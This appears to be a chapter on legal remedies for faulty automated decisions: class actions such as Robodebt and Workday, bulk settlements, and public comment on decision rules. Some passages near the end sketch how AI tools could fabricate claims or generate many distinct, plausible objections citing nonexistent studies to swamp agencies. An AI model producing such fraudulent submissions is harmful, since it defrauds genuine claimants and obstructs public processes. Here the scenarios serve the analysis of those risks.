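Stopping new errors also leaves the earlier ones uncorrected. In the average of 4.6 weeks before an alarm, the system will have denied about 17,700 claims, some 1,400 of them wrongfully. The agency still has to reopen those files, and the people affected may not know that anything went wrong.

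## Class challenges to an AI system

An agency that learns it has wrongly denied 1,400 claims may reopen them, or it may fix the software and leave the old decisions in place. A class challenge, which a few people bring for everyone affected by the same system, can force the agency to reopen those decisions. The result covers even people who never knew they had been wronged.

Grouping claims also makes it worthwhile to sue. In the invented benefit system, a wrongly denied claim is worth $2,000. Suppose proving that the system misreads a form costs $500,000 in expert witnesses and lawyers' time. No single claimant would spend that, but split among the 6,000 people the fault wronged, it comes to about $83 each.

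### The steps of a case

The lawyers first need a reason to think that many people suffered the same wrong. An audit, a monitoring alarm, or a series of reversals on appeal with the same cause could supply one. Often they notice that many of their clients describe the same problem.

The people who bring the case must then have standing, meaning an injury that the court recognises, and this requirement can greatly shrink a class. TransUnion, an American credit bureau, used software that compared only people's names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. The class had 8,185 members with a misleading alert in their files. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to outside businesses could recover damages for the alerts, although the software had made the same mistake about the rest.

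American federal courts must next certify the class. It must have too many members to join individually, the members must share a common question, and the people leading the case must have typical claims and represent the rest adequately. If the class wants money, the common questions must also outweigh the individual ones. Australia has no certification stage. Seven people with related claims and one substantial common issue can start a class action there, and a defendant who wants it stopped must ask the court.

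The claimants next need evidence about the system, which the decision-maker usually holds. They then have to prove the fault, sometimes with the kind of random sample an auditor would draw. Most large cases settle before that point, and a judge has to approve the settlement because it binds people who took no part in the negotiations. Finally, someone has to identify the class members and pay them.

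### One model for everyone

In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), about 1.5 million women accused the retailer of discriminating against them in pay and promotion. The Supreme Court refused to let them sue as one class, largely because thousands of local managers had made the decisions, each for their own reasons. If Wal-Mart had scored everyone with a single model, experts could have tested that model once, and the results would have applied to every woman it scored. Whether the software in the benefit system misreads the form is a common question of this kind, with one answer for the whole class.

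AI can also make a class harder to form. When an insurer gives every customer the same printed leaflet, a court can decide once whether it was misleading. If a chatbot replaces the leaflet, customers with identical policies may get different answers, so somebody would have to read every conversation. Replacing a call centre need not have this effect, because human advisers' answers also vary. Personalised processing makes a class harder to form only if it replaces something more uniform, and only if the differences matter to the legal claim.

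A law can make class challenges easier or harder depending on what it prohibits. The facts are the same for every member if the wrong lies in how a company designed or trained a model, or in its decision to use it, but they differ if the wrong lies in what the model told a particular person. In a suit against the pharmacy chain CVS, the claimant argued that the company's video interview software was a lie detector test, which Massachusetts law prohibits for job applicants. On that theory, every applicant who took the interview had a claim, whatever score the software gave them.

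Decision-makers often reply that the software only made recommendations and that people decided each case separately. In two American lawsuits, much depended on this argument.

The first concerns nH Predict, a tool the insurer UnitedHealth uses to estimate how long a patient will need nursing care after leaving hospital. The estates of two dead policyholders sued in November 2023 in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. They alleged that the insurer used the tool to cut off care that doctors had ordered, that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. Because so few people appealed, the 90% reversal rate is weak evidence of how often the tool errs, as was the invented system's 59%. UnitedHealth says the tool is a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

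In February 2025 the judge threw out most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He kept the contract claims, which depend on whether UnitedHealth broke a promise in its policy documents that clinical staff would make these decisions. He also excused the claimants from finishing Medicare's own appeals first. The court could decide for everyone at once whether UnitedHealth broke its promise, but not whether each patient needed, say, three more weeks in a nursing home. Even a clear win could therefore leave the court with thousands of medical files to argue about.

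The second is *Mobley v. Workday*, in which Derek Mobley says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that use Workday's hiring software and that the software screened him out because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 the judge ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of those employers, which let him pursue one supplier instead of many separate employers. In May 2025 she provisionally let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over. Workday objected that the applicants had different qualifications and had applied to different employers, who used the tools in different ways. The judge thought that they still shared a central question, whether Workday's recommendation system disadvantaged older people.

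Workday had also warned that its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period, so the group might include hundreds of millions of people. The judge did not accept the group's size as a reason not to notify applicants of the case. In July 2025 she extended the group to applicants processed with features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought. Each applicant has to opt in, and Workday can still ask the court to break up the group once there is more evidence. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

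### Who gets to see the evidence

A claimant who can't examine the system has to argue from outcomes alone. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions in 19 countries between 2012 and 2025, covering jobs, credit, housing, healthcare, criminal justice, benefits and platforms. It recorded how much evidence the challengers obtained and whether they succeeded, defining success as a judgment, an injunction, an official finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

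| Access to evidence | Resolved cases | Succeeded | Still ongoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 51 | 45 (88%) | 1 |
| Partial | 58 | 56 (97%) | 30 |
| None | 11 | 1 (9%) | 17 |

The six failures with full access were all suits against online platforms, which American law protects from liability for much of what their users post. The one success without access came in California, where public and political pressure ended mass lockouts from unemployment benefits. An explanation from the decision-maker seemed to make no difference, since the four challengers who received a detailed explanation without evidence all lost.

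The contrast is large, but it rests on 11 cases without access. One success in 11 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 41%, and the 17 unresolved cases could change the figure a lot. Stewart did all the coding himself, and his counts of losses vary slightly from table to table. He accepts that the pattern almost certainly reflects selection, since lawyers turn away cases they can't prove and judges may order disclosure more readily in strong ones. A case counted as having partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, and as having none if their claims stayed general. Challengers with a strong case can nearly always be specific, so the access measure also partly reflects the strength of the case.

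Some evidence is available without inspecting the model. Stewart cites a $365,000 settlement with the tutoring company iTutorGroup, where an American regulator could see from the pattern of rejections that the software was filtering out older applicants. A class has an advantage over a lone claimant, who has only one outcome, because it can compare thousands.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, is the fullest example of what a class challenge can do after individual appeals have failed to stop a system. It used simple automation that most people would not now call AI. The government spread each benefit recipient's income, as recorded by the tax office, evenly over the fortnights of the period and compared the result with what the person had reported.

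Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. The system averages her earnings over the whole year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. She appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits, so the system proposes a debt.

She then had to explain the discrepancy, and if she didn't provide enough information, the government declared that she owed the money. It deducted the debt from later benefits, took it from tax refunds or bank accounts, or sent debt collectors. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people in this way and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

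Some people appealed and won. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026), the judge who approved the final settlement, noted that the government kept the scheme going despite numerous Administrative Appeals Tribunal decisions rejecting income averaging, and despite legal advice that it was unlawful. Each tribunal decision cancelled only one person's debt, so the government could accept the loss and keep averaging everyone else's income. Because it did not challenge the rulings in court, no judge had to settle the question for everyone. An agency that gives way to the few who appeal can keep applying an unlawful rule for years at little cost.

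Lawyers filed the class action on 19 November 2019, and the government stopped relying on averaging alone that same month. In *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists*, Fraser and Stardust (2025) conclude that the threat of liability ended the practice after tribunal decisions, press reports, an ombudsman's report and a Senate committee had failed to. They interviewed 20 Australian litigators, campaigners and academics, including a barrister who had worked on the class action, and those with a litigation background were the most positive about suing. The class action may not have been the only cause, because a separate test case brought by Deanna Amato was about to be heard, and the government conceded on 27 November that her debt was invalid.

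Before the 2021 settlement, the government had already promised to cancel the debts and refund the A$751 million. It had repaid A$707.9 million by then, so the class action was mostly about interest. The government agreed to pay another A$112 million, including A$8.4 million for the class's legal costs. The rest was to be shared by about 394,000 people, an average of roughly A$260 each.

The Federal Court of Australia also had to decide whether the deal was fair between class members. About 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the class would get nothing but would still lose the right to sue over the same matters. Their debts rested on payslips and other real records, and the judge thought their claims would probably fail. He approved the deal and let only the 680 people who had objected leave the class. Proof that ministers or officials had known the scheme was unlawful would have supported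 a much larger claim, but he saw little evidence of this and wrote that a blunder is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

Then a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel documents and testimony, reported on the scheme in 2023 and found evidence that the class had never seen. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the lawyers appealed against their own settlement in September 2024 and added a claim for misfeasance in public office, the knowing or reckless abuse of official powers. The government agreed to a second settlement. Attorney-General Rowland announced it in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* and said its size reflected the harm done.

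Beach approved the new deal on 23 June 2026 and set the old one aside. The new deal is worth up to A$548.5 million, made up of A$475 million in compensation, up to A$60 million for administration and A$13.5 million for legal costs. People keep whatever they received in 2022. The class now also includes people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of a member, because the court accepted that many deaths were connected to the debts.

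| | First settlement (2021) | Second settlement (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | A$112 million, including legal costs | A$475 million, plus costs |
| People sharing it | About 394,000 | About 125,000 |
| Average share | About A$260 | About A$3,500 |

The averages are only a guide because individual shares differ. The second average is based on what remains after A$35 million for Omni Bridgeway, which financed the later litigation, and some small payments. Omni Bridgeway wants more and took the matter to the appeals court in August (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

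SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure seems to include the A$1.76 billion in debts that the government had no right to claim. As of September, class members were due to receive their payments before the end of 2026, 11 years after the scheme began, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

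### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan made a similar mistake at almost the same time. In October 2013 its unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a system that looked for fraud in benefit claims. Among other faults, MiDAS spread a worker's earnings over a whole quarter and treated reports of weeks without income as lies. It sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and treated a failure to reply as proof of fraud. The state then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.

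The agency later reviewed about 22,000 fraud findings that the software had made with no human involvement, and reversed 93% of them. As part of settling a federal lawsuit in 2017, it reviewed all of its roughly 63,000 fraud findings from the period. About 44,000 were wrong, and the agency repaid some $21 million.

Compensation took much longer. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, filed in 2015, the state argued first that the plaintiffs had sued too late and then that they could not claim damages for a breach of the state constitution. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected the first argument in 2019 and the second, by four votes to three, in 2022. The state agreed to pay $20 million a few months later. In both countries the refunds came years before the compensation, probably because the government's own records showed who had paid and how much, while the government could contest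 every other kind of loss.

### Europe's representative actions

Under the EU's Representative Actions Directive of 2020, organisations sue on behalf of consumers. Each member state designates qualified entities, usually consumer associations, which can seek injunctions or redress. To seek an injunction ordering a company to stop a practice, an organisation doesn't need permission from the affected consumers or proof that anyone lost money. When it seeks compensation or other redress, consumers must agree to take part, either by opting in or by not opting out.

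The EU's Representative Actions Directive covers breaches of the GDPR and the AI Act, but only when a trader has harmed consumers. Someone refused a loan by a bank's scoring system probably qualifies, but someone refused a job doesn't, because a job applicant isn't a consumer. A welfare agency applying benefit law is probably not a trader, so the victims of a European equivalent of Robodebt would need another route. The AI Act's high-risk rules have also been postponed, so the organisations entitled to sue under the directive have little to enforce under that Act for now.

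The GDPR protects only identifiable individuals, whether or not they are consumers. People can authorise an organisation to claim compensation for them. Article 80(2) lets member states allow organisations to sue without that authority, though not for compensation. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that such actions are allowed, in a case a German consumer association had brought against Meta over apps on Facebook.

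This leaves a gap for groups that exist only as a pattern in data. Suppose a city uses anonymised statistics to decide which streets its inspectors visit, and the model keeps picking one poor district. This burdens the residents as a group, but the city may not have processed any one resident's personal data. The AI Act recognises risks to "groups of persons" but gives such groups no right of their own to sue. The gap is narrower for decisions that individuals can appeal, because a refusal addressed to a named person nearly always involves her personal data.

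National law can go further. A Dutch foundation is suing Oracle and Salesforce over online tracking on behalf of about 10 million internet users, under a Dutch law that includes everyone in the country who doesn't opt out. But users in other countries who were tracked in the same way have to opt in or bring their own case.

### From a finding to a payment

People do not get paid just because a court rules that a system was faulty. Suppose a court finds that the invented system misreads a form, and the agency's records show that 20,000 of the people denied that year had used that form. The fault caused 6,000 of them to be wrongly denied and the other 14,000 were rightly denied, but nobody knows who belongs to which group.

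Reopening every file would occupy all of the agency's reviewers for two years. At their usual error rates, they would correct 5,400 wrongful denials and create 1,400 wrongful grants. The agency could instead run the repaired software on the 20,000 files, as it might after an audit, and find nearly all 6,000 wrongful denials with little staff time. If the software wrongly approved 2% of the other 14,000, it would create 280 wrongful grants. But it would use only what is in the file, and a claimant who gave up after the refusal may never have sent her latest medical report.

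The court could instead order a payment by formula. The 6,000 people are owed $12 million in total, so dividing it equally among all 20,000 would give each person $600.

| Method | Wrongly denied people paid in full | Rightly denied people paid | Cases for reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reopen every file | 5,400 | 1,400 | 20,000 |
| Re-run the repaired system | Nearly 6,000 | 280 | Few |
| Equal payment to everyone | 0 | 14,000 | None |

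The formula produces the correct total but pays everyone the wrong amount. Each wrongly denied person receives $1,400 too little, and 70% of the money goes to people who were owed nothing. The formula also ignores the harm that followed a denial, so a woman who missed her rent and was evicted gets the same $600 as a man who found work the following week.

Formulas work far better when the decision-maker took money than when it refused to pay. Australia could return exactly what it had collected from each person because it had a record of every dollar. Some people whose debts it cancelled had probably been overpaid, though, since a person could owe a real debt even if averaging was an unlawful way to calculate it. In a case like Workday's, most rejected applicants would not have got the job anyway, and no record shows which ones would have.

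Sorting people more precisely costs money too. The administrator of the second Robodebt settlement has to assess each person's claim, and expects to spend about A$57 million, or about A$455 for each of the 125,000 people registered. When class members are owed only a few hundred dollars each, a crude formula may be the only affordable option.

### Medicare's backlog of hospital appeals

The United States has already tried a bulk remedy for a flooded appeals system. In the late 2000s Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people, began paying contractors a share of any past overpayments they found. Many of their findings were that a hospital had admitted a patient who should have been treated as an outpatient. Hospitals appealed, and could do so in bulk because they had lawyers, standard arguments and thousands of similar claims.

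Appeals to Medicare's administrative law judges rose from 59,600 in the 2011 fiscal year to more than 384,000 in 2013, according to the federal appeals court that heard the hospitals' complaint about the delays. By July 2014, more than 800,000 appeals were waiting, and the judges could decide about 72,000 a year. Clearing the backlog at that rate would have taken 11 years, although the law gave the judges 90 days to decide each case.

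In August 2014 the government offered hospitals 68% of the value of their denied inpatient claims if they dropped the appeals. By June 2015 more than 1,900 hospitals had accepted, settling about 300,000 claims for roughly $1.3 billion without any review of the claims' merits.

A flat settlement offer is most attractive to claimants with weak cases. A hospital that expected to win half its appeals after several years of waiting would gladly take 68% now, while one that expected to win 90% had a reason to refuse. The government therefore probably overpaid for weak claims. It required each hospital that settled to include all its eligible claims, which stopped hospitals from settling their weak cases and pursuing their strong ones. But hospitals with mostly weak claims could still accept the offer while those with mostly strong claims refused it.

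The offer also rewarded volume, because a hospital got 68% of whatever it had appealed, whether that was every case or only its strongest ones. If agencies became known for settling this way, an adversary with an AI drafting tool would have a strong incentive to file as many appeals as possible and wait for an offer.

The settlement did not solve the problem either. More than 400,000 appeals were still pending in late 2018, when a court ordered the health department to clear them by the end of the 2022 fiscal year. The department did so after Congress paid for many more judges and staff. The hospitals acted in good faith, and many of them won, but an ordinary profit motive and cheap repeat filing were enough to produce several times as many appeals as the system could hear.

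### False claimants, leverage and weak settlements

A class challenge is hard to flood while the court decides whether the system is faulty, but easier to flood when money is paid out. Someone who files 30,000 junk appeals adds 30,000 cases to a reviewer's queue, but the court still has one question to answer, such as whether the system misreads a form.

Suppose the agency pays $12 million into a fund and invites the 6,000 wrongly denied people to claim up to $2,000 each. If 30% respond, as they did with appeals, the fund pays $3.6 million to 1,800 people. Now suppose an adversary uses AI agents to submit 16,200 false claims that the administrator can't tell from real ones. The fund is too small to pay every claim in full, so each gets about $667. The adversary takes $10.8 million, leaving $1.2 million for the 1,800 real claimants.

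The best defence is to avoid relying on claim forms where the decision-maker already knows who was affected. In the Robodebt case the government held the list and wrote to the members itself, so an outsider could not easily invent a victim. But under the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), members still had to register by 6 March 2026 or lose their right to compensation. The court later accepted registrations up to 15 May and readmitted 531 people who had opted out of the case and changed their minds. Even so, the 125,000 who registered are fewer than a third of the number who had faced an unlawful debt. Where no list exists, for example of everyone a pricing algorithm overcharged in a shop, claim forms may be unavoidable.

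Mass filing also gives claimants leverage, most clearly against companies. American courts generally enforce contracts in which customers or workers give up class actions and agree to resolve disputes individually in private arbitration. Lawyers responded by filing thousands of individual cases at once. The delivery company DoorDash owed a fee of about $1,900 for each case its couriers brought, and in February 2020 a federal judge ordered it to arbitrate with 5,010 of them. That meant around $9.5 million in fees before an arbitrator considered any of the claims. The couriers may well have had good claims, but the pressure to settle would have been nearly the same if they hadn't. AI tools make it cheaper to recruit claimants and draft their papers, and perhaps to invent some of them.

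The decision-maker can exploit class challenges too, by settling cheaply. A settlement usually ends the claims of everyone in the class, so a company facing several rival suits would like to settle with whichever lawyers will accept the least. The lawyers may be tempted, since an early deal pays their fees without the risk of a trial. Class members rarely notice. Only about 0.1% of the first Robodebt class filed an objection, and the judge wasn't sure all of those were meant as objections.

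Courts need someone whose job is to oppose a proposed settlement. Australian judges can appoint a contradictor, an independent lawyer who argues for the members' interests. In 2021 the contradictor in the Robodebt case agreed that A$112 million was a very favourable result overall, but argued that about 254,000 people who would get nothing from it should be allowed to leave the class. The judge disagreed. Lawyers Weekly's *Australia's largest class action settlement to be assessed despite objections* reports that the court appointed a contradictor for the second settlement over the objections of the class's own law firm, which wanted to run the payment scheme itself. The firm kept that work, but must report its costs to an independent assessor and the government every quarter.

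None of these safeguards would have revealed in 2021 that the first settlement was too low. The contradictor and the judge relied on the evidence they had, and the documents that raised the value of the case emerged only when a Royal Commission demanded them. The class could return to court because the government agreed to set the old settlement aside. A company that had settled for a quarter of what the case later proved to be worth would have no reason to agree.

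## Public comment on the decision rule

In rule comment, a decision-maker publishes a draft rule and invites anyone to object before it is used. If the Australian government had done this with Robodebt's averaging formula, a casual worker could have pointed out that her income changes from one fortnight to the next.

Public comment on the rule can also reach a harm that appeals, audits and alarms miss. Suppose the invented benefit system reads every document correctly, but its rule ignores physiotherapists' reports, and a claimant has seen only a physiotherapist since the spring. On appeal, she can argue only that the agency got her case wrong, not that the rule is wrong, and she loses because the reviewer applies the same rule. An auditor marks the denial as correct, so the weekly error count doesn't rise. A court could strike the rule down if it were unlawful, but unwise rules are often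 lawful.

### Where American law draws the line

In January 1900 a group of Denver landowners objected to paying for the paving of their street. The city had divided the cost among the lots and promised that the council would hear written objections. The owners filed eleven, complaining among other things that the charges were arbitrary and bore no relation to how much each lot gained. The council met without telling them, declared that nobody had objected to the way it divided the cost, and confirmed the charges.

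In *Londoner v. City and County of Denver*, Justice Moody (1908) wrote for the US Supreme Court that Denver had denied lot owners due process. The city let them file objections, but it also had to give them a hearing where they could support those objections with argument, "however brief", and, if necessary, proof. The Court required a hearing only on the charge for each lot, not on the earlier decisions to pave the street and create the paving district.

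Seven years later, the state raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40%, and a company complained that it had not been heard. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the company in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization of Colorado* (1915). Justice Holmes, who had dissented in the paving case, reasoned that when a rule covers more than a few people, they cannot all have a direct voice in it, and that their protection is their power, "immediate or remote", over those who make the rule. He distinguished the paving case because it involved a small number of people, each exceptionally affected on individual grounds.

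Under *Bi-Metallic*, the Constitution gives claimants no right to be heard on a rule that covers a million benefit claims. Public comment on rules in the United States is instead based on a statute, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946.

The line matters partly because agencies can use rules to shorten hearings. To refuse disability benefits, the Social Security Administration must show that a claimant could do some job that exists in the national economy. Until 1978 a vocational expert usually testified about this at each hearing, and critics complained that the experts treated similar people differently. The agency replaced much of the testimony with a published grid. An official classifies the claimant's physical ability, age, education and work experience, then looks up the answer for that combination.

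Carmen Campbell, a hotel maid with a back condition, fell foul of it. The judge at her hearing found that she was 52, had a limited education and an unskilled work history, and could still do light work. The grid indicated that enough jobs existed for such a person, so he refused her claim. An appeals court ruled that the agency had to name specific jobs she could do. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983) reversed that ruling. What Campbell herself could do was an individual question, which needed evidence at a hearing. How many jobs existed for people with her abilities was the same question for everyone, and the agency could settle it once by rulemaking. The Court noted that claimants could still offer evidence that the grid did not fit them. (Campbell later reapplied, and the agency found her disabled from January 1981.)

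The decision would let an agency save its reviewers some time. Suppose half the hearing time in the invented system goes to a general question, such as how recent a medical report has to be. If a rule settled that question, reviewers could hear 20,000 appeals a year instead of 10,000. That would still be less than half of the 44,000 that arrive in the AI scenario with one appeal each.

An AI system that reads a file and returns a verdict fits the precedent badly, because it decides the individual question and the general one together. Rulemaking could probably settle how the system weighs age against education, but it could not settle whether the March report concerns the right injury.

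### From draft to court review

In the United States, an agency first publishes a notice of the proposed rule. People then submit what the Administrative Procedure Act calls "data, views, or arguments", as ACUS's *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) explains, and the agency must consider the relevant matter in them. The agency then issues the final rule with its response to the comments, usually at least 30 days before the rule takes effect.

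The agency doesn't have to accept any comment, but courts expect it to answer every significant point. A point is significant, roughly, if, were it true, the rule would need changing or would look unreasonable. Someone harmed by the final rule can then sue, and a court may send the rule back to the agency if it exceeded its powers, acted arbitrarily or ignored a significant point.

Most draft rules attract few comments. GAO's *Tax Regulations* (2026) examined ten randomly selected proposed tax rules. One received 11,050 comments, but half received 11 or fewer and one received none, although the public had a median of about two months to respond. Well-paid specialists watch tax rules, whereas a draft rule on how software reads disability files might get comments only from a few charities and the company that sells the software.

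Agencies can also avoid the procedure. The Act exempts rules about benefits, loans, grants and contracts, though some agencies follow the procedure for those rules anyway or have to under other laws. An agency may regard its AI system as an internal tool and never treat the settings as a rule, but a court may disagree. In 2018 an Arkansas judge barred the state from using an algorithm that had cut home-care hours for disabled people, because the state had adopted it without proper public notice.

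### What the draft has to reveal

A draft rule that says only "We will use AI to assess eligibility" gives the public nothing specific to comment on. The draft for the invented system would need to include four things.

One choice open to public comment is the target, meaning what the model was trained to predict. If it predicts what past officials would have decided, it will copy their mistakes. If it predicts whether people are earning a year later, it will count those who went back to work in pain as fit. Claimants can spot that problem without knowing any statistics.

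The agency should also list the inputs, with examples of the documents and of what the software extracts from them. A hospital clerk might then notice that staff tick a box marked "improved" after any reduction in pain, while the software treats the ticked box as a sign that the patient can work. The agency's engineers are unlikely to know how staff use the box.

Commenters also need to see the cut-offs together with the consequences of errors. Suppose the system scores each file from 0 to 100 on how strongly it suggests that the claimant can work, and refuses anyone who scores at or above a cut-off, currently 70. The agency has tested two other cut-offs.

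| Cut-off | Wrongful denials | Wrongful grants | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 14,000 | 11,000 | 25,000 |
| 70 | 10,000 | 16,000 | 26,000 |
| 75 | 7,500 | 22,000 | 29,500 |

An agency could propose a cut-off of 65 and truthfully call it the most accurate option. But moving from 70 to 65 adds 4,000 wrongful denials to avoid 5,000 wrongful grants, which is an improvement only if a wrongful denial is less than 1.25 times as bad as a wrongful grant. Moving from 70 to 75 is an improvement if a wrongful denial is more than 2.4 times as bad. Engineering can't determine how bad a wrongful denial is relative to a wrongful grant, so the public has the strongest claim to be heard on this part of the rule. If the agency publishes only the cut-off it prefers, commenters can't see that it has made a choice.

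Whether publishing these details would help people game the system remains in dispute.

### Why numbers are not supposed to count

If 50,000 people submit the same comment, the agency needs to answer it only once. A guest on Federal News Network's *Agencies are looking for effective ways to deal with mass comments* explained that an agency may report how many people made a point, but need not give it more consideration than if one person had made it. The process is meant to collect information, and repeating an argument adds none. In principle, this makes rule comment much harder to overload than an appeals queue.

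The Center for Progressive Reform, an American policy group, objects that opponents of mass comments use the "not a plebiscite" argument as a red herring to discourage people from taking part, though it agrees that agencies should filter out fake comments. Its objection has some force when an agency is judging how bad one error is compared with another, because it is relevant to that judgment that many people care.

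The 2017 net neutrality proceeding is the best-known test. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, proposed to repeal rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received about 22 million comments, of which nearly 18 million were fake, according to a New York Attorney General's investigation reported in Arbel's *New York Attorney General* (2021). Nextgov/FCW's *Spamming democracy* (2023) attributes more than 8.5 million of the fakes to a campaign for repeal led by broadband companies, whose contractors submitted many comments under real people's names without their knowledge. One computer science student sent over 7 million in favour of the existing rules, using software that made up names and addresses.

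The FCC repealed the rules. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld most of the repeal but sent three issues back to the agency, including public safety, which emergency officials had raised in their comments. A specific argument from a few people who knew the subject had an effect that millions of form letters did not. This suggests that the legal principle held despite the volume of comments.

The fake comments still hurt the genuine commenters, because at most about one comment in five was real and someone browsing the docket could not tell which. Some people found comments in their names endorsing a policy they had never heard of. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021) reported that three of the firms that collected the names agreed to pay $4.4 million and change their practices. The investigators linked the firms involved to about a million more fake comments in other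 rulemakings, according to Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*.

### What changes when AI writes the comments

Those floods were easy to process because they were repetitive. ACUS's *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), a draft report, describes a flood in which only 6% of the comments were unique. Software can group identical letters, and staff then read one from each group. But officials at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, told GAO that AI words each person's comment differently even when the comments all make the same point.

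A rule on reporting digital asset transactions, proposed in August 2023, drew 44,821 comments, and some commenters said they had used AI. If 6% of the comments had been unique and each took three minutes to read, staff would have needed about 135 hours. If AI had reworded every comment, so that staff had to read them all, they would have needed about 2,240 hours, or more than a year of one person's work. The real figure was probably in between, since the IRS's software did find duplicates. Officials said that they had enough staff at the time and that the volume did not substantially delay the rule.

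Other commenters on that rule complained that people had "spammed" the agency with AI-written submissions, which would make their own concerns harder to hear. IRS officials say they have to consider every unique comment, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Because the agency must answer significant points, an adversary who understood the procedure would submit many different points that look significant, rather than simply a large number of comments. Suppose honest commenters on the invented system's rule raise 40 such points and each takes ten hours to check and answer, for a total of 400 hours. A company that wants to delay the rule has an AI system write 400 more, each of which makes its own technical objection and cites a plausible study. Answering these takes another 4,000 hours. Staff can dismiss a point once they find that its study doesn't exist, but they have to look for the study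 first, and if they wrongly dismiss a genuine point, a court may send the whole rule back. None of the known floods of comments has worked like this, but the duty to answer significant points leaves the agency open to it.

The number of comments can still matter politically. In 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of Southern California, received 20,000 comments opposing a rule meant to encourage heat pumps over gas heaters. QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026) reports that this was far more than usual, and that the agency's own executive director got an email thanking him for his "opposition". The board later narrowly rejected the rule. Nobody has shown that the comments decided the vote, though elected officials do count letters. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* warns that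 volume becomes a worse measure of public feeling as more people use AI, and that any process relying on volume rewards both sides for escalating.

According to Planning Magazine, the South Coast agency contacted about 175 of the apparent senders to check whether they had written to it. Five replied, and three of them said they had not sent a comment. That is alarming but imprecise. Even if the five were typical, the true share who had not sent a comment could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. With 200 replies from a random sample, the agency could have measured that share to within 7 percentage points. It did not establish whether AI had written the emails.

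It seems that an agency should check whether a rule comment came from a real person who agreed to send it, and whether its account is true, rather than whether AI wrote it. A nurse who asks a chatbot to tidy up her account of a hospital form still gives the agency useful information.

### How authorities have responded

Japanese officials blocked certain internet addresses during a consultation on the national energy plan and also dismissed responses in batches. German authorities consulting on environmental impact assessments dismissed responses in batches too. Schmitz and colleagues think these measures contained the strain. British councils' consultations on local development plans have grown in volume and complexity, and the councils have started using AI to analyse responses.

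Each measure can keep genuine comments from being considered. Blocking an address shuts out everyone who shares it, possibly an entire office or university, while an organised campaign can switch to another address. A batch reply answers the points most letters share and misses a letter that adds a local fact.

AI summaries can also leave out a point because too few commenters make it. Suppose ten hospital clerks explain the problem with the "improved" box, and the agency's software reports every theme that appears in at least 1% of comments. If 500 people comment, the clerks make up 2% and the theme appears in the summary. If 40,000 comment, they make up 0.025% and the theme disappears, though nobody intended to exclude it. The sentiment tools that Schmitz and colleagues mention are worse, since they count how many people are for or against and leave out why. An agency using AI would do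 better to have it search for points that no other comment makes, and to have a person read those.

RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood* recommends software that finds positions shared by people who otherwise disagree. Ten thousand letters making the same point would then count as one view. RadicalxChange, which promotes such tools, admits that an adversary could invent many different people who disagree on everything except one point, and it relies on identity checks to catch this. The clerks would also do badly under this method, because few people outside hospitals have an opinion about the box.

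Its opening example is a planning application rather than a rule. In May 2026 supporters of a Sydney go-kart track, helped by AI, sent the council 3,682 submissions, up from a previous record of 800. The track's operator boasted that the 345,000 words would take staff 45 days to read, but at an ordinary reading speed it would take about 23 hours. The submissions averaged 94 words, and many probably came from people who simply like go-karts.

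American agencies are still deciding how to handle mass and AI-written comments. ACUS recommended in 2021 that agencies use software to remove duplicates, encourage groups to send one comment with many signatures, and flag computer-generated comments. The IRS has no policy on mass or AI-written comments and no way to identify AI-written ones. By June 2026 some agencies were considering systems to screen out comments that AI might have written, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). Such a screen would also reject genuine comments that people wrote with AI. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would give every agency a year to adopt a policy on mass and AI-written comments. Free Press, a group that campaigned for net neutrality, argued in 2021 that agencies must not treat genuine mass comments like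 fraudulent ones, and the same concern applies to any policy written under the bill.

### Rules that AI companies write for themselves

No statute requires private developers to consult anyone about how their models behave, but some have done so. In May 2024, OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and accepted feedback through an online form for two weeks. When it released a new version in February 2025, it said that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had led to some of the changes.

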